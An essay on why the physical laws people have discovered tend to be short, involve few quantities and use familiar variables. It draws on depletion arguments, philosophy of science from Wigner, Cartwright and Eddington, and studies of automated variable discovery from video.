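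If the search continues until T is ten times as large, people find 99 more laws, with an average class of 2.7. This second period takes nine times as much work as the first and yields little more than half as many laws. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) predicts this kind of pattern in any field with many dissimilar problems, with each tenfold increase in resources adding roughly the same amount of progress. The paper cites evidence including data on drug approvals and the history of research.

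The model assumes that laws are independent, but one discovery can make others much easier. Newton's laws of motion, for example, gave later physicists a starting point for most of mechanics. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) uses a related model that treats species, elements and planets as coupons an explorer is trying to collect. Independence is a more natural assumption for planets than for laws, since finding one asteroid seldom tells an astronomer where to look for the next.

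### The depletion argument

If people find the easy laws first, each new discovery should take more effort than the last. Max Planck remarked on this trend, and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher named a principle of increasing effort after him. In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, Rescher (1996) describes science as the exploration of a space whose dimensions are physical quantities such as temperature, pressure and field strength. People started near everyday conditions, where they could use their unaided senses. Once they have made the main discoveries their equipment allows, they reach what Rescher calls "discovery saturation". Further progress then requires better equipment, which gets more expensive, especially near physical limits such as absolute zero, where each step closer is much harder than the last.

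Rescher borrows the astronomer Arthur Eddington's analogy of a fisherman whose net has a two-inch mesh and who therefore never learns about smaller fish. The analogy makes much the same point as the streetlight joke. But Rescher's argument is about access to data, and he thinks interesting phenomena are no more common near everyday conditions than far from them. If he is right, a law that applies only at extreme temperatures could be very short and still cost billions to find.

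Scott Alexander's blog post *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument* compares scientists to foragers at a new camp. On the first day, food is everywhere, and a forager can collect 1,200 points' worth in 12 hours. Later, the ground near the camp is bare. A forager may have to walk six hours to reach ground that is half depleted, and can then collect only 300 points' worth in the remaining six. The walk stands for the years a scientist spends learning what others already know. Taller foragers, who stand for exceptionally able scientists, can still reach fruit near the camp that others had to leave.

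Alexander predicts from this that early scientists should make more and larger discoveries than later ones, make them younger, and more often be amateurs. An amateur forager with two hours to spare does reasonably well at first, but later cannot reach the good ground in that time. These trends should be slower for the most brilliant scientists. They should also not hold in fields that earlier generations could not work in, just as foragers who found a cave full of mushrooms next to the camp would briefly do as well as the first arrivals.

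Some of the evidence fits depletion, the idea that easier discoveries are made first, leaving harder ones. Alexander quotes research by Jones and Weinberg, who found that physicists made their great discoveries young in the 1920s and 1930s, while the mean age for Nobel-winning work in physics since 1980 is 48. But careers may also have changed, since a scientist now needs a laboratory and a good network to get credit. Alexander guesses that depletion accounts for about 75% of the trends. He also tried to check whether discoverers are younger in machine learning, a new field, but couldn't tell.

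In both versions of the argument, later laws should take more work to find because researchers must first build equipment or study. The amount of that work doesn't have to depend on the length of the next law.

### Evidence that discovery is getting harder

The best-known measurements come from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produce it. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers at the time of the study as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year. For the whole US economy, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Most of that fall comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort, which the team estimated by dividing research spending by the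 wages of highly educated workers.

These results depend on Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea as an improvement by a constant percentage. By that measure, a team that raised crop yields by the same number of tonnes every year would become less productive over time, because each gain would be a smaller percentage of the total. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

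Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measure ideas by patents. They tracked patenting by US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input rose. Firms that increased their patenting still tended to become more productive, at a fairly steady rate, but the part of firms' growth that patenting did not account for declined. On this evidence, the slowdown that Bloom and colleagues measured may have little to do with a shortage of ideas.

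Neither study can show much about physical laws. Engineers can make a denser chip without finding a new law, and a new law may not raise productivity for decades. Patents are an especially poor measure because US law does not allow patents on laws of nature.

More relevant evidence comes from *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001), which uses publication data on 19th-century physics and mathematics. The data support diminishing returns except in the early phases of each discipline, when the number of first-rate contributions seems to grow with the square root of total output, faster than the logarithmic growth Rescher expected. But the returns also fluctuate a great deal, and in mathematics the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms grew at least as fast as effort. This count does not show whether the later formulas were longer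 or less important.

Discoveries can also continue at a steady rate while becoming harder to make. Arbesman reports that zoologists have discovered mammal species at a fairly constant rate of about 250 a decade, even though the average newly found mammal has become much smaller. Arbesman models the rate of discovery as research output multiplied by ease, so growing effort can make up for declining ease. Sometimes there is nothing left to find. Anatomists found the last major organ in the human body, the parathyroid gland, in 1880.

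### Short laws that came late

When people find a law depends on the equipment they have as well as on the law's length. Ohm's law is V = IR, where V is the voltage across a wire, I the current through it and R its resistance. Its right-hand side has three symbols, counting operations, compared with eight for Newton's law of gravitation. But Georg Ohm published it in 1827, 140 years after Newton published his. Nobody had a source of steady current until Alessandro Volta built the first battery in 1800. In 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted reported that a current deflects a compass needle, which gave Ohm a way to measure current.

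Constantin and colleagues give E = mc² and the formula for black hole entropy as two other examples of short laws that were found late. The table lists several more laws.

| Law | Year | Symbols | What people needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, F = μN | 1493 | 3 | Blocks and weights |
| Gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r² | 1687 | 8 | Accurate observations of planets |
| Electric force, F = kq₁q₂/r² | 1785 | 8 | A balance for very weak forces |
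| Ohm's law, V = IR | 1827 | 3 | Steady currents and a way to measure them |
| Planck's radiation formula | 1900 | 24 | Precise measurements of heat radiation |
| Mass and energy, E = mc² | 1905 | 4 | Special relativity |
| Einstein's field equations, G_μν = (8πG/c⁴)T_μν | 1915 | 10 | The mathematics of curved space |
| Black-hole entropy, S = k_B Ac³/4Għ | 1970s | 12 | General relativity and quantum theory |

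Eight famous laws are too few to establish a trend, and choosing different ones could make the pattern look stronger or weaker. But they do show that, across different fields, a law's length is a poor guide to when it was found.

This supports a reply to the depletion argument, that new instruments and concepts keep bringing easy laws within reach. Suppose, in the discovery model, that an instrument opens a new field with 100 undiscovered laws in each of the four classes. The average class of the unknown laws drops from 3.3 to 2.8, still well above the 1.5 of the known ones. Opening more fields of the same kind would lower it further, but never below 2.5, the average for an untouched field. New fields would cancel the bias only if they contained a much larger share of easy laws than the old one did.

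The reply is stronger for the next few discoveries than for unknown laws as a whole. The first laws people find in a newly opened field will mostly be from the easiest class, so a computer system's success on known laws could be a fair guide to how well it will do with data from such a field. In a field that people have studied for centuries, that success would probably overstate how well the system will do.

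People can also improve at research without a new field opening. The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that such improvement has generally outpaced the rising difficulty over the long run. In the model, better methods would raise the rates of discovery, but if they raised every rate by the same factor, people would still use up the easier classes first.

Einstein's field equations are a less convincing counterexample than Ohm's law because they are much longer than their notation suggests, like the equation on the Standard Model mug. G_μν describes the curvature of space and time, and T_μν describes the matter and energy there. Because of the subscripts, one line stands for ten equations, and each component of G_μν abbreviates a long expression in ten functions and their derivatives.

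Comparing Newton's theory and Einstein's in the same quantities is fairer. In Newton's theory, a planet of mass m at distance r from the Sun has gravitational energy −GMm/r, where M is the Sun's mass. Adding the term −GML²/(mc²r³), where L is the planet's angular momentum, gives the orbit that general relativity predicts and makes the formula 15 symbols longer. The extra term is so small that 19th-century astronomers could detect its effect only as a slow turning of Mercury's orbit. In this case the longer law came later, and astronomers needed better data to find that the shorter one was incomplete.

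No published study appears to plot the complexity of equations against their dates of discovery. The 852 formulas from the Cambridge handbook would be a reasonable starting point. Researchers would have to date each one and decide how to count abbreviations such as G_μν. They would also need to compare laws within a field and measure time from when the necessary instruments became available, because cases like Ohm's law could otherwise hide a real trend. Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because physicists were inventing more compact notation over the same centuries.

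## Why known laws involve few quantities

Planck's radiation formula has 24 symbols but only two variables, the frequency of the radiation and the temperature. To map how the energy depends on them, a physicist could measure it at ten frequencies for each of ten temperatures, which makes 100 measurements. With ten variables, the same method would require ten billion measurements, or 317 years at one per second. A law short enough to fit on one line can therefore still be hard to find if it involves many quantities.

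### How measurements multiply

With k variables and ten values of each, there are 10^k combinations to try. An experimenter can take fewer measurements by choosing a standard value for every variable and changing one variable at a time, which takes 9k + 1 measurements. A more careful experimenter can also try every combination of values for each pair of variables while keeping the rest at their standard values.

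| Variables | One at a time | Every pair | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 28 | 271 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 46 | 856 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 91 | 3,736 | 10,000,000,000 |

Changing one variable at a time works well for Newton's law of gravitation. Doubling one mass doubles the force, whatever the other mass and the distance are, so 28 measurements would show the whole pattern. This method fails when the effect of one variable depends on the others. In an oiled bearing, for example, more speed reduces friction while the metal surfaces still touch, but increases it once a full film of oil separates them. Which effect occurs depends on the load and the oil, so an engineer who tested speed at a single load could get a rule that is backwards at another. Experimenters have to test at least some combinations of variables to find out which kind of law they are dealing with.

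These counts are for an experimenter who knows nothing about the form of the law. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues showed that choosing between candidate formulas takes far less data, but that helps only if someone has measured all the relevant variables and let them vary.

### Holding everything else still

When many quantities affect a result, physicists usually create a situation in which only a few matter. How fast an object falls depends on its weight, size and shape, and on the air around it. In *Two New Sciences*, Galileo set out to find a definition of accelerated motion that fits how bodies actually fall. He used a hard, round bronze ball and a wooden beam about 12 cubits (roughly six metres) long. He cut a straight groove along the beam, lined it with smooth parchment, raised one end by a cubit or two and let the ball roll down.

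Each of these choices removed a variable or reduced its effect. Bronze is dense, so the air hardly slowed the ball. The smooth groove reduced friction. The gentle slope made the motion slow enough to time by weighing the water that ran out of a vessel. That left distance and time. Galileo found that the ball rolled four times as far in twice the time.

The arrangement also hid the effect of the ball's spin, which does matter. On a flat ramp, a rolling ball accelerates only five-sevenths as fast as one that slides without friction, because some of the energy goes into making it spin. But the ball's spin stayed proportional to its speed throughout each run, so it changed the constant in Galileo's law but not the form.

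In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), the physicist Eugene Wigner argued that physics would be impossible if every phenomenon depended on an unmanageable number of conditions, and that it takes skill to find the ones that don't. He considered Galileo's restriction to fairly heavy bodies the most important step in isolating the phenomenon of free fall. Two heavy rocks dropped together land together whether or not it is raining, and whoever drops them. Air would affect the fall of two feathers far more.

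The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gives such arrangements a much larger role. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of her book *The Dappled World*, she argues that regular behaviour comes from "nomological machines". A nomological machine is an arrangement of parts that behaves the same way each time it runs, because the arrangement is fixed enough and both the parts' capacities and the environment are stable enough. Laboratories and much modern technology are full of them.

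Some systems in which few quantities matter occur naturally. A planet's orbit is almost an ellipse, as Kepler found, because the Sun's pull on it is much stronger than any other influence. The other planets' pull makes the orbit deviate slightly from an ellipse, but the Sun has more than 99% of the mass in the solar system, and the space around the planets is nearly empty. Kepler could therefore study Mars as though it and the Sun were alone. If Mars had orbited one of three stars of similar mass, the same law of gravity would have applied, but he probably would have found no simple curve. In *Reasonably effective*, the physicist Frank Wilczek (2007) has an imaginary devil's advocate point out that even Newton and Poincaré struggled with three bodies, and that the best way to predict such orbits today is basically to calculate them numerically.

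In her *Introduction* to a symposium on the book, Cartwright argues that experimental success supports a law only for situations where the theory can describe everything that happens, because experimenters model the influences they know how to model and work hard to exclude the rest. She also suggests that some events may follow no law at all. *For Fundamentalism*, by the philosopher Carl Hoefer, defends the opposite view, that there are laws that hold for all physical phenomena.

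The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *The Reach of the Law*, objects that shielding is only a matter of degree. No laboratory gets rid of all gravity, dust and friction. If there were no laws where many forces act at once, there would be none in laboratories either. This is a good reason to doubt that laws hold only in laboratories. But the selection effect requires only that people found most of their laws in places where they could ignore most influences. Lipton accepts that most successful quantitative models apply in such places.

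Known laws also involve few quantities because physicists leave out those whose effects are too small to measure. *A naturalist account of the limited, and hence reasonable, effectiveness of mathematics* gives the example of Maxwell's equations, which later needed corrections for the scattering of light by light. It argues that people use the simplest version of a law because it is easier for them to use.

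### Choosing problems that suit mathematics

Physicists also choose which phenomena to study, and this may help answer a puzzle Wigner posed. Mathematicians develop many concepts for their own reasons, yet some later describe nature far more accurately than anyone had reason to expect. Newton could check his law of gravitation only to within about 4%, but it turned out to be accurate to within a ten-thousandth of 1%. Heisenberg's original rules for quantum mechanics assumed a regularity that the electrons in a helium atom don't have, yet the more mathematical version of the theory gave helium's lowest energy correctly to one part in ten million. Wigner compared physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who keeps opening doors on the first or second try, and saw no rational explanation for their success.

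In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics* (1980), the mathematician Richard Hamming offered four partial explanations for why mathematics describes nature so well. The first was that we see what we look for. He thought some laws owe a lot to the assumptions and tools people bring to nature. For example, an influence that spreads evenly in three dimensions covers a sphere whose area grows as r², so its strength has to fall as 1/r². About 60% of physical constants start with 1, 2 or 3, mainly because of how people use numbers. Hamming added that science answers comparatively few of the questions people ask. But he had also helped calculate how the first atomic bomb would behave, and the test matched the calculations even though no small-scale trial had been possible. He concluded that his four explanations together were not enough.

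In *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics*, the engineer Derek Abbott (2013) argues that mathematics works less well than Wigner supposed and that people cherry-pick its successes. He says researchers publish the models that work and forget the millions that didn't. They have also made impressive progress with linear systems, in which the response to several causes is the sum of the responses to each, but much less with nonlinear ones. This preference makes sense because an experimenter can study ten causes of a linear system one at a time, whereas the number of measurements grows quickly when causes have to be studied in combination.

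Abbott's best example is the transistor. In the 1970s, transistors were micrometres long and engineers could derive elegant equations for them from basic physics. Modern transistors are much smaller, and effects that were once negligible now dominate, so engineers use empirical models in simulation software instead. The old equations had few quantities because the devices were large enough that the others had little effect.

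According to *Is mathematics an effective way to describe the world?* (2013), a news report on the essay, Abbott counts mathematics as effective only when it gives compact expressions that apply to many situations. He believes there are many more cases where it doesn't, but there is no agreed way to count them, so "many more" is his judgement.

Sylvia Wenmackers answers that we don't see the unused mathematics. Besides its complaint about counting pages, *Mathematics Is Physics* objects that most pages by theoretical physicists may be wrong about the world too, including those on the 19th century's many mechanical models of the ether. It adds that even a small share of useful mathematics might be surprisingly large. If monkeys at typewriters had written the mathematics, it would be astonishing for 0.01% of it to apply to anything. For undiscovered laws, phenomena without a mathematical description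 matter more than mathematics without a use. CERN Courier's *Trick or Truth?* (2017), a review of the book containing Wenmackers's essay, notes that people tend to ignore such phenomena too, and gives human consciousness as a prime example.

*Computational Platonism* (2025) suggests that mathematicians, too, have been selective, always favouring systems with simple rules and rich consequences. The universe seems to be such a system, so we should expect physicists to find uses for existing mathematics. This explains why the two subjects fit together, but it assumes that the universe's rules are simple.

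Wilczek (2006), in the first part of *Reasonably effective*, compares the choice of problems to an archer who shoots first and then draws a bull's-eye around the arrow. One of his examples comes from a field he has worked in himself, the quantum Hall effect, which appears in extremely pure semiconductors at very low temperatures and in very strong magnetic fields. Physicists have studied these conditions far more than their technological importance justifies, because a beautiful mathematical theory applies there.

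Researchers have had much less success when they chose a phenomenon first and then looked for its laws. Wilczek lists turbulence, friction and protein folding as common and important phenomena that remained largely a "mathematical wilderness" despite much effort. Eighteen years later, *Decoding complexity* (Vinuesa, Cinnella and colleagues, 2024) still listed turbulence and biological processes among the things researchers struggle to understand at a deeper level. It attributes the difficulty to large numbers of variables, nonlinearity and activity at many scales at once. AI systems now predict protein structures very well, but not with a compact formula.

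We can't tell from Wilczek's list how common such failures are, because he picked cases he already knew had resisted mathematics. A fairer test would use phenomena chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on whether mathematics works on them. He comes closer to this when he describes the view from his porch in New Hampshire, with a rippled lake, clouds and a family of loons, and asks which part of it anyone could derive from beautiful equations. He answers that physicists have to build machines like the Large Hadron Collider, and then clean up the raw output, to see those equations at work.

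Selecting problems that suit simple laws doesn't make the known laws less true. It can explain why textbooks are full of successes, but not why a law keeps working on cases nobody had in mind when it was written. Astronomers used Newton's law to discover Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, a problem Newton could hardly have selected to suit his law. Wilczek agrees that a search for beautiful laws would fail if there were none to find, and credits their existence mainly to symmetry and locality. Wigner's puzzle is compatible with a biased sample, because nature can have some remarkably accurate laws in few quantities even if people misjudge how typical they are.

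### Hidden laws or no laws

If a phenomenon depends on many variables and nobody has found a compact law for it, there may be a compact law still to be found, only a long one, or none at all. Lipton's example is a thousand-dollar bill fluttering down through a city square. No one has a model that predicts where it will land, and he asks whether the best explanation is that no law covers the case or that people are not clever enough to find it.

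To test the argument that there are no laws where models fail, Lipton asks whether people would have had more success if there had been a law. He says he has no idea, because those regions might be too complicated for people to model even if laws govern them completely. He finds it just as weak to argue from success in simple regions that there are laws elsewhere, because we would expect that success either way.

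Centuries of failure to find a compact law would be good evidence that none exists for a two-variable phenomenon, but much weaker evidence if the phenomenon has ten variables, because people would probably have missed the law even if it existed. Suppose that at first a compact law is as likely to exist as not. If people would have found an existing law 95% of the time, their failure lowers the probability that there is one to about 5%. If they would have found it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%.

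Better evidence would have to come from the phenomenon itself. Experimenters could repeat a measurement while holding more and more conditions fixed. If the results agree more closely each time, quantities they had been ignoring were affecting the outcome. If the scatter remains, they may have missed a quantity, or the system may be chaotic or truly random.

Researchers could also train a flexible prediction program on every quantity they can measure, then test it on new cases. Good predictions would show that a regularity exists, even if no one had a formula for it. They could then remove or combine inputs. If the program still predicted well from two or three combinations, they could probably find a compact law. If removing any input made its predictions worse, any law in those quantities would have to be complicated. They would also need to test the program in other laboratories, because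 a rule that works in only one place may describe a local mechanism.

Water pipes show what it looks like when a hidden law turns up. The pressure lost along a smooth pipe depends on the speed of the fluid, its density ρ, its viscosity η and the width of the pipe. Ten values of each would take 10,000 measurements. But engineers found that, with the pressure loss in suitable units, only one combination matters:

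Re = ρvD/η,

where v is the speed and D the width. This is the Reynolds number. Measurements with water, oil and air all fall on the same curve, so ten well-chosen values can trace it. For moderately turbulent flow, the curve is close to

f = 0.316/Re^(1/4),

where f is the pressure lost over a length of one pipe width, divided by ½ρv². Turbulence is on Wilczek's list, and the detailed motion of the eddies really is a wilderness. But this average effect follows a short law that would be very hard to see in a table of the four original quantities.

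Failing to find such a law never quite rules one out, because mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every set of data. Researchers can answer a version of Lipton's question for computer programs. They can build artificial systems with many variables, some with a compact law and some without, and count how often a program finds the law when there is one. They would then know how much to conclude from the program's failures, at least on phenomena that resemble the artificial systems. They can't test human science this way, because they would have to rerun history.

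### Many parts, few quantities

Laws with few variables can describe large systems. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and specifying the position and velocity of each one takes six numbers, even ignoring rotation. Yet the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, uses only pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas.

It works because almost everything about the individual molecules averages out. The pressure is the combined push of molecules bouncing off the walls, and for a thin gas it satisfies

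pV = ⅔NE,

where N is the number of molecules and E is their average energy of motion. E is proportional to the temperature, which gives the ideal gas law. The exact path of any molecule makes no difference. Random variations in the total shrink roughly as 1/√N, so for a litre of air they are less than one part in 100 billion. Even the kind of gas drops out.

People found the ideal gas law by studying two quantities at a time. In 1662, Robert Boyle published measurements showing that the pressure of trapped air rises as its volume falls, at a roughly constant temperature. In 1802, Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac reported how gases expand when heated at constant pressure. Others could later combine such results into one equation because its quantities simply multiply and divide, as they do in Newton's law of gravitation.

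How hard a law is to find depends on how many quantities still matter after the details average out, so the number of parts is a poor guide. Thin gases are an easy case because their molecules are mostly far apart and hardly affect each other. Near the point where a gas turns into a liquid, more of the details matter, and physicists need something like the longer van der Waals equation.

Averaging fails more seriously when a few parts matter much more than the rest, or when the order of the parts matters. Changing a single amino acid can change how a protein folds. An engineer who knew only the average height of Li and colleagues' oiled steel disk would have missed the slight rise where friction was highest.

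## Why known laws use quantities people could measure and name

Engineers found the short law for pressure loss in pipes by using the Reynolds number. Every known law relates quantities that somebody has defined, so a law can remain undiscovered until somebody defines the right ones.

### A pendulum in angles, coordinates and pixels

Take a uniform rod of length L that swings from one end. If θ is its angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the rod's motion follows

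θ̈ = −(3g/2L) sin θ,

where two dots mean acceleration and one dot means velocity. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, use this form. Its right-hand side has 11 symbols.

Now suppose that nobody had thought of using angles, and that physicists tracked the free end of the rod by its horizontal position x and its height y, both measured from the pivot. The same motion then takes two equations:

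ẍ = x(3gy/2 − ẋ² − ẏ²)/L²

ÿ = −(3gx²/2 + y(ẋ² + ẏ²))/L²

These equations have 18 and 20 symbols, counting each velocity as one. They also need the condition x² + y² = L², because the rod doesn't stretch. Even the shorter equation has seven more symbols than the one for the angle. If each extra symbol multiplies the number of candidate formulas by five or six, as in the exhaustive search described earlier, a blind search would have to try roughly 80,000 to 280,000 times as many formulas.

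The motion is even harder to describe with a formula in terms of pixels. A small colour video frame, 128 pixels on each side, has 49,152 numbers. A pixel on the wall behind the rod keeps the same colour until the rod sweeps across it, changes briefly, and changes back. The video contains everything needed to predict the swing, but no short formula gives a pixel's next value from its present one.

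No set of quantities makes every law short. A planet in a circular orbit satisfies r = R if r is its distance from the Sun, but x² + y² = R² in x and y coordinates. For an object moving in a straight line, x and y coordinates can give y = b, while distance and angle give r = b/sin φ. People kept the quantities that shortened the laws they were working on.

Posner and colleagues similarly argue that in machine learning, useful variables are the ones that allow compact, reusable mechanisms. The best sign that a quantity is worth defining is a simple law that uses it, but finding that law usually requires defining the quantity first.

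The work of trying every combination grows quickly with the number of quantities. Raising each of four measured quantities to a whole-number power between −2 and 2 and multiplying the results gives 625 combinations. Ten quantities give nearly ten million, not counting combinations that involve sums, angles or rates of change. Considering units can narrow the search a lot. In the pipe example, the only combinations without units are the Reynolds number and its powers, though someone had to define viscosity before anyone could find them this way.

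### Quantities that took a long time to define

Galileo first thought that a falling body's speed grows in proportion to the distance it has fallen. Under that rule, a body at rest would never start to fall, since zero distance means zero speed. He later replaced distance with time, which gives constant acceleration. Both versions use only distances and times, so he could not have worked out which relation to consider through better measuring equipment alone.

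Force and motion caused more confusion. In 1644 René Descartes proposed that the total of size times speed never changes. Two equal lumps of clay that collide head-on and stop are a counterexample, because the total drops to zero. Giving speed a direction fixes the rule, because the total, now called momentum, is then zero before the collision as well as after it. In 1686 Gottfried Leibniz argued that the true measure of force was mass times speed squared, which is twice what physicists now call kinetic energy. Newton's second law, published a year later, used "force" differently, to mean whatever changes a body's momentum.

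People can use an instrument long before they have a clear concept of what it seems to measure. Thermometers had been in use for more than a century when the chemist Joseph Black distinguished temperature from heat around 1760. Melting a gram of ice takes about as much heat as warming the water from 0 to 80 °C, yet the thermometer stays at 0 °C until the ice has melted. Anyone who took its reading as the amount of heat would conclude that no heat was going in. Once heat and temperature are treated as separate quantities, a short law describes how the water warms, Q = mcΔT, where Q is the heat, m the mass, ΔT the rise in temperature and c a constant for the substance.

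Entropy needed both of these concepts and a scale of absolute temperature, which William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1848. When heat Q enters a body at absolute temperature T, the body's entropy rises by Q/T. Suppose 1,200 joules flow from a body at 400 kelvins to one at 300. The hot body loses 3 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 4, so the total rises by 1. If the heat flowed the other way, the total would fall by 1, which never happens on its own. Energy is conserved in either direction, so a physicist who knew only about energy could not say which way the heat would flow. In terms of entropy, the law is that the total for an isolated system never falls. Rudolf Clausius named entropy in 1865, four decades after Sadi Carnot published the analysis of steam engines on which Clausius built.

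Hod Lipson, whose laboratory ran the video experiment described below, told the technology news site Motherboard that finding variables is "an art, there is no systematic way". He told Columbia Engineering (2022) that people had known for millennia that objects move quickly or slowly, but that Newton needed velocity and acceleration as formal quantities.

Physicists have also had to give up some quantities. Before relativity, most assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, regardless of who observes them. In Einstein's theory, the answer depends on how the observer is moving, so a search for laws in terms of universal simultaneity would have failed no matter how good the data were.

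These examples include only quantities that people eventually defined. We know how long it took to define entropy, but we have no such record for useful quantities that nobody has thought of. The examples still show that a missing concept can delay the discovery of a short law for decades when the measurements are already available.

### Eddington's net

Rescher used Arthur Eddington's fishing net to illustrate limited access to data. In Eddington's own version, from *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the net also stands for limited concepts. In the passage, reproduced on the history of mathematics website MacTutor, an ichthyologist looks over his catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that plenty of smaller creatures slip through the mesh. The ichthyologist replies that anything his net can't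 catch isn't fish.

Eddington explains that the net represents our "sensory and intellectual equipment". The ichthyologist cannot tell from the catch which of his two rules comes from the net. In a 1940 review, *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*, Broad points out that the ichthyologist could have worked out the rule about length without fishing if he had noticed the size of the mesh. He would then have stated it correctly, as a rule about the fish he can catch.

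The ichthyologist's reply has some merit. In *Scientific Epistemology*, the book's first chapter, Eddington holds that every piece of physical knowledge says what would result from some observation that someone could specify, even if it is impractical to carry out. If no possible observation bears on something, physicists can reasonably leave it out. But a quantity that nobody has defined may still be observable. Electric current, for example, was left out of physics until people had specified how to measure it. Quantities like this, which are observable but not yet defined, are the ones that matter for the selection effect.

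Eddington went much further, believing that all the fundamental laws of physics are "wholly subjective" and that a physicist could work them out by examining the net. He claimed the same for four constants of nature, including the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, about 1,840. Broad grants that some laws might come from our equipment, but says that each case needs its own proof and that a particular number cannot follow from purely general premises. *Eddington, Physics and Philosophy*, a review in the Catholic journal *Blackfriars*, objects that the derivations depend on relativity and quantum theory, which physicists accept because of experiments.

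The selection effect can exist even if Eddington's stronger claim is false. Ohm's law can be entirely a fact about wires and still be in the textbooks partly because people had found a way to define and measure current.

The standard reply to the parable is that instruments have greatly widened the net. Human eyes respond to light with wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, while physicists now record everything from radio waves to gamma rays. They also measure magnetic fields and neutrinos, which nobody can feel. Instruments sometimes detect things that have no name yet. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing near a covered electrical tube, and called the cause X-rays because he didn't know what it was.

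Instruments help overcome the limits of our senses, but they do much less to overcome the limits of our concepts, because most instruments measure quantities that someone has already defined. No meter reads entropy directly, so physicists have to calculate it from other measurements. Concepts also affect which data researchers keep. Automatic filters at the Large Hadron Collider discard the great majority of collisions, based on what physicists decided beforehand would count as interesting.

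The *Blackfriars* review argues that physicists keep their methods of interpretation because those methods have worked, not because the human mind imposes them. If so, physicists can replace concepts that fail, as they did with universal simultaneity, and the bias against unfamiliar quantities should weaken over time. It probably remains strongest against quantities that combine many readings, since no single instrument would show anything odd. For example, an unknown kind of radiation can make a screen glow, but someone watching a video would not notice an unknown quantity that combines 49,152 pixel values.

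### Counting variables in a video

Chen and colleagues at Columbia University tried to automate this step. Their program received videos of moving systems and had to find each system's state variables, the smallest set of quantities that fully describes it at a given moment. A single pendulum has two, its angle and angular velocity, while a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the first, has four.

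The program works in three steps:

1. A neural network learns to predict the next video frames from the current ones, passing the information through a much shorter list of numbers on the way.
2. A statistical method estimates how many independent quantities those lists contain. If only one quantity varies, the lists form a line, and searching twice as far from any point finds about twice as many neighbours. With two quantities it finds four times as many, and with d quantities 2^d times as many. The estimate need not be a whole number.
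3. A second network compresses each list into that many numbers, rounded to a whole number, and learns to reconstruct the list from them. The compressed numbers are the program's state variables.

The team simulated four of its nine systems and used real footage of the other five, including a four-hour YouTube video of a lava lamp. The "air dancer" was a toy about 41 cm tall with a fan in its base. It tended to stand upright on its 9-volt battery, so the researchers ran it at 6.7 volts to keep it flapping.

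Zhang and Lipson later applied a new program to the same nine systems in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024). The table compares the results.

| System | Known number of variables | 2022 estimate | 2024 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Spiral chemical wave | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
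| Swing stick (two pivoting rods) | 4 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Double pendulum with a spring | 6 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Air dancer | Unknown | 8 | 3.6 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 8 | 5.0 |
| Fire | Unknown | 24 | 8.0 |

The 2022 estimates are roughly right where the answer is known, although 4.7 is closer to five than to four. Lipson told Columbia Engineering that his team thought it was close enough. For the systems where the answer is unknown, the later estimates are between a third and about five-eighths of the earlier ones. When Zhang and Lipson reran the 2022 program, it gave 4.3 for the air dancer and 5.1 for the lava lamp, which suggests that much of the drop comes from the estimation method rather than from better variables. Chen and colleagues also tried five estimation methods on their known systems, and for circular motion the answers ranged from 2.2 to 6.3. They could see which method worked best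 because they knew the correct answer, but nobody can check the estimate for a fire this way.

The researchers settled on four variables for the double pendulum but had trouble interpreting them. Two loosely matched the angles of the arms. The other two didn't closely match any of the velocities, energies or combinations of known quantities the researchers tried. The program also found different variables each time they restarted it, though always the same number. Columbia Engineering presented this under the headline "Alternative Physics", and Lipson suggested that some phenomena may look complex because people describe them with the wrong variables.

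He may be right, but the mismatch with named quantities is weak evidence that he is. Any reversible transformation of a complete set of variables gives another complete set. If a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω (in suitable units) predict its motion, so do θ + ω and θ − ω, or θ and ω + θ³. Nothing in the program favored the familiar pair. Posner and colleagues cite a proof that observations alone cannot determine the choice, because infinitely many sets of variables fit equally well. A program needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, to choose among them.

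In *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary published alongside the study, Kramer adds that the discovered variables have no units and that an expert still has to interpret them. The program could predict the double pendulum's motion without producing a short equation for it. Its variables would count as an alternative physics only if they made some law simpler than the variables humans use do, and the study did not show this.

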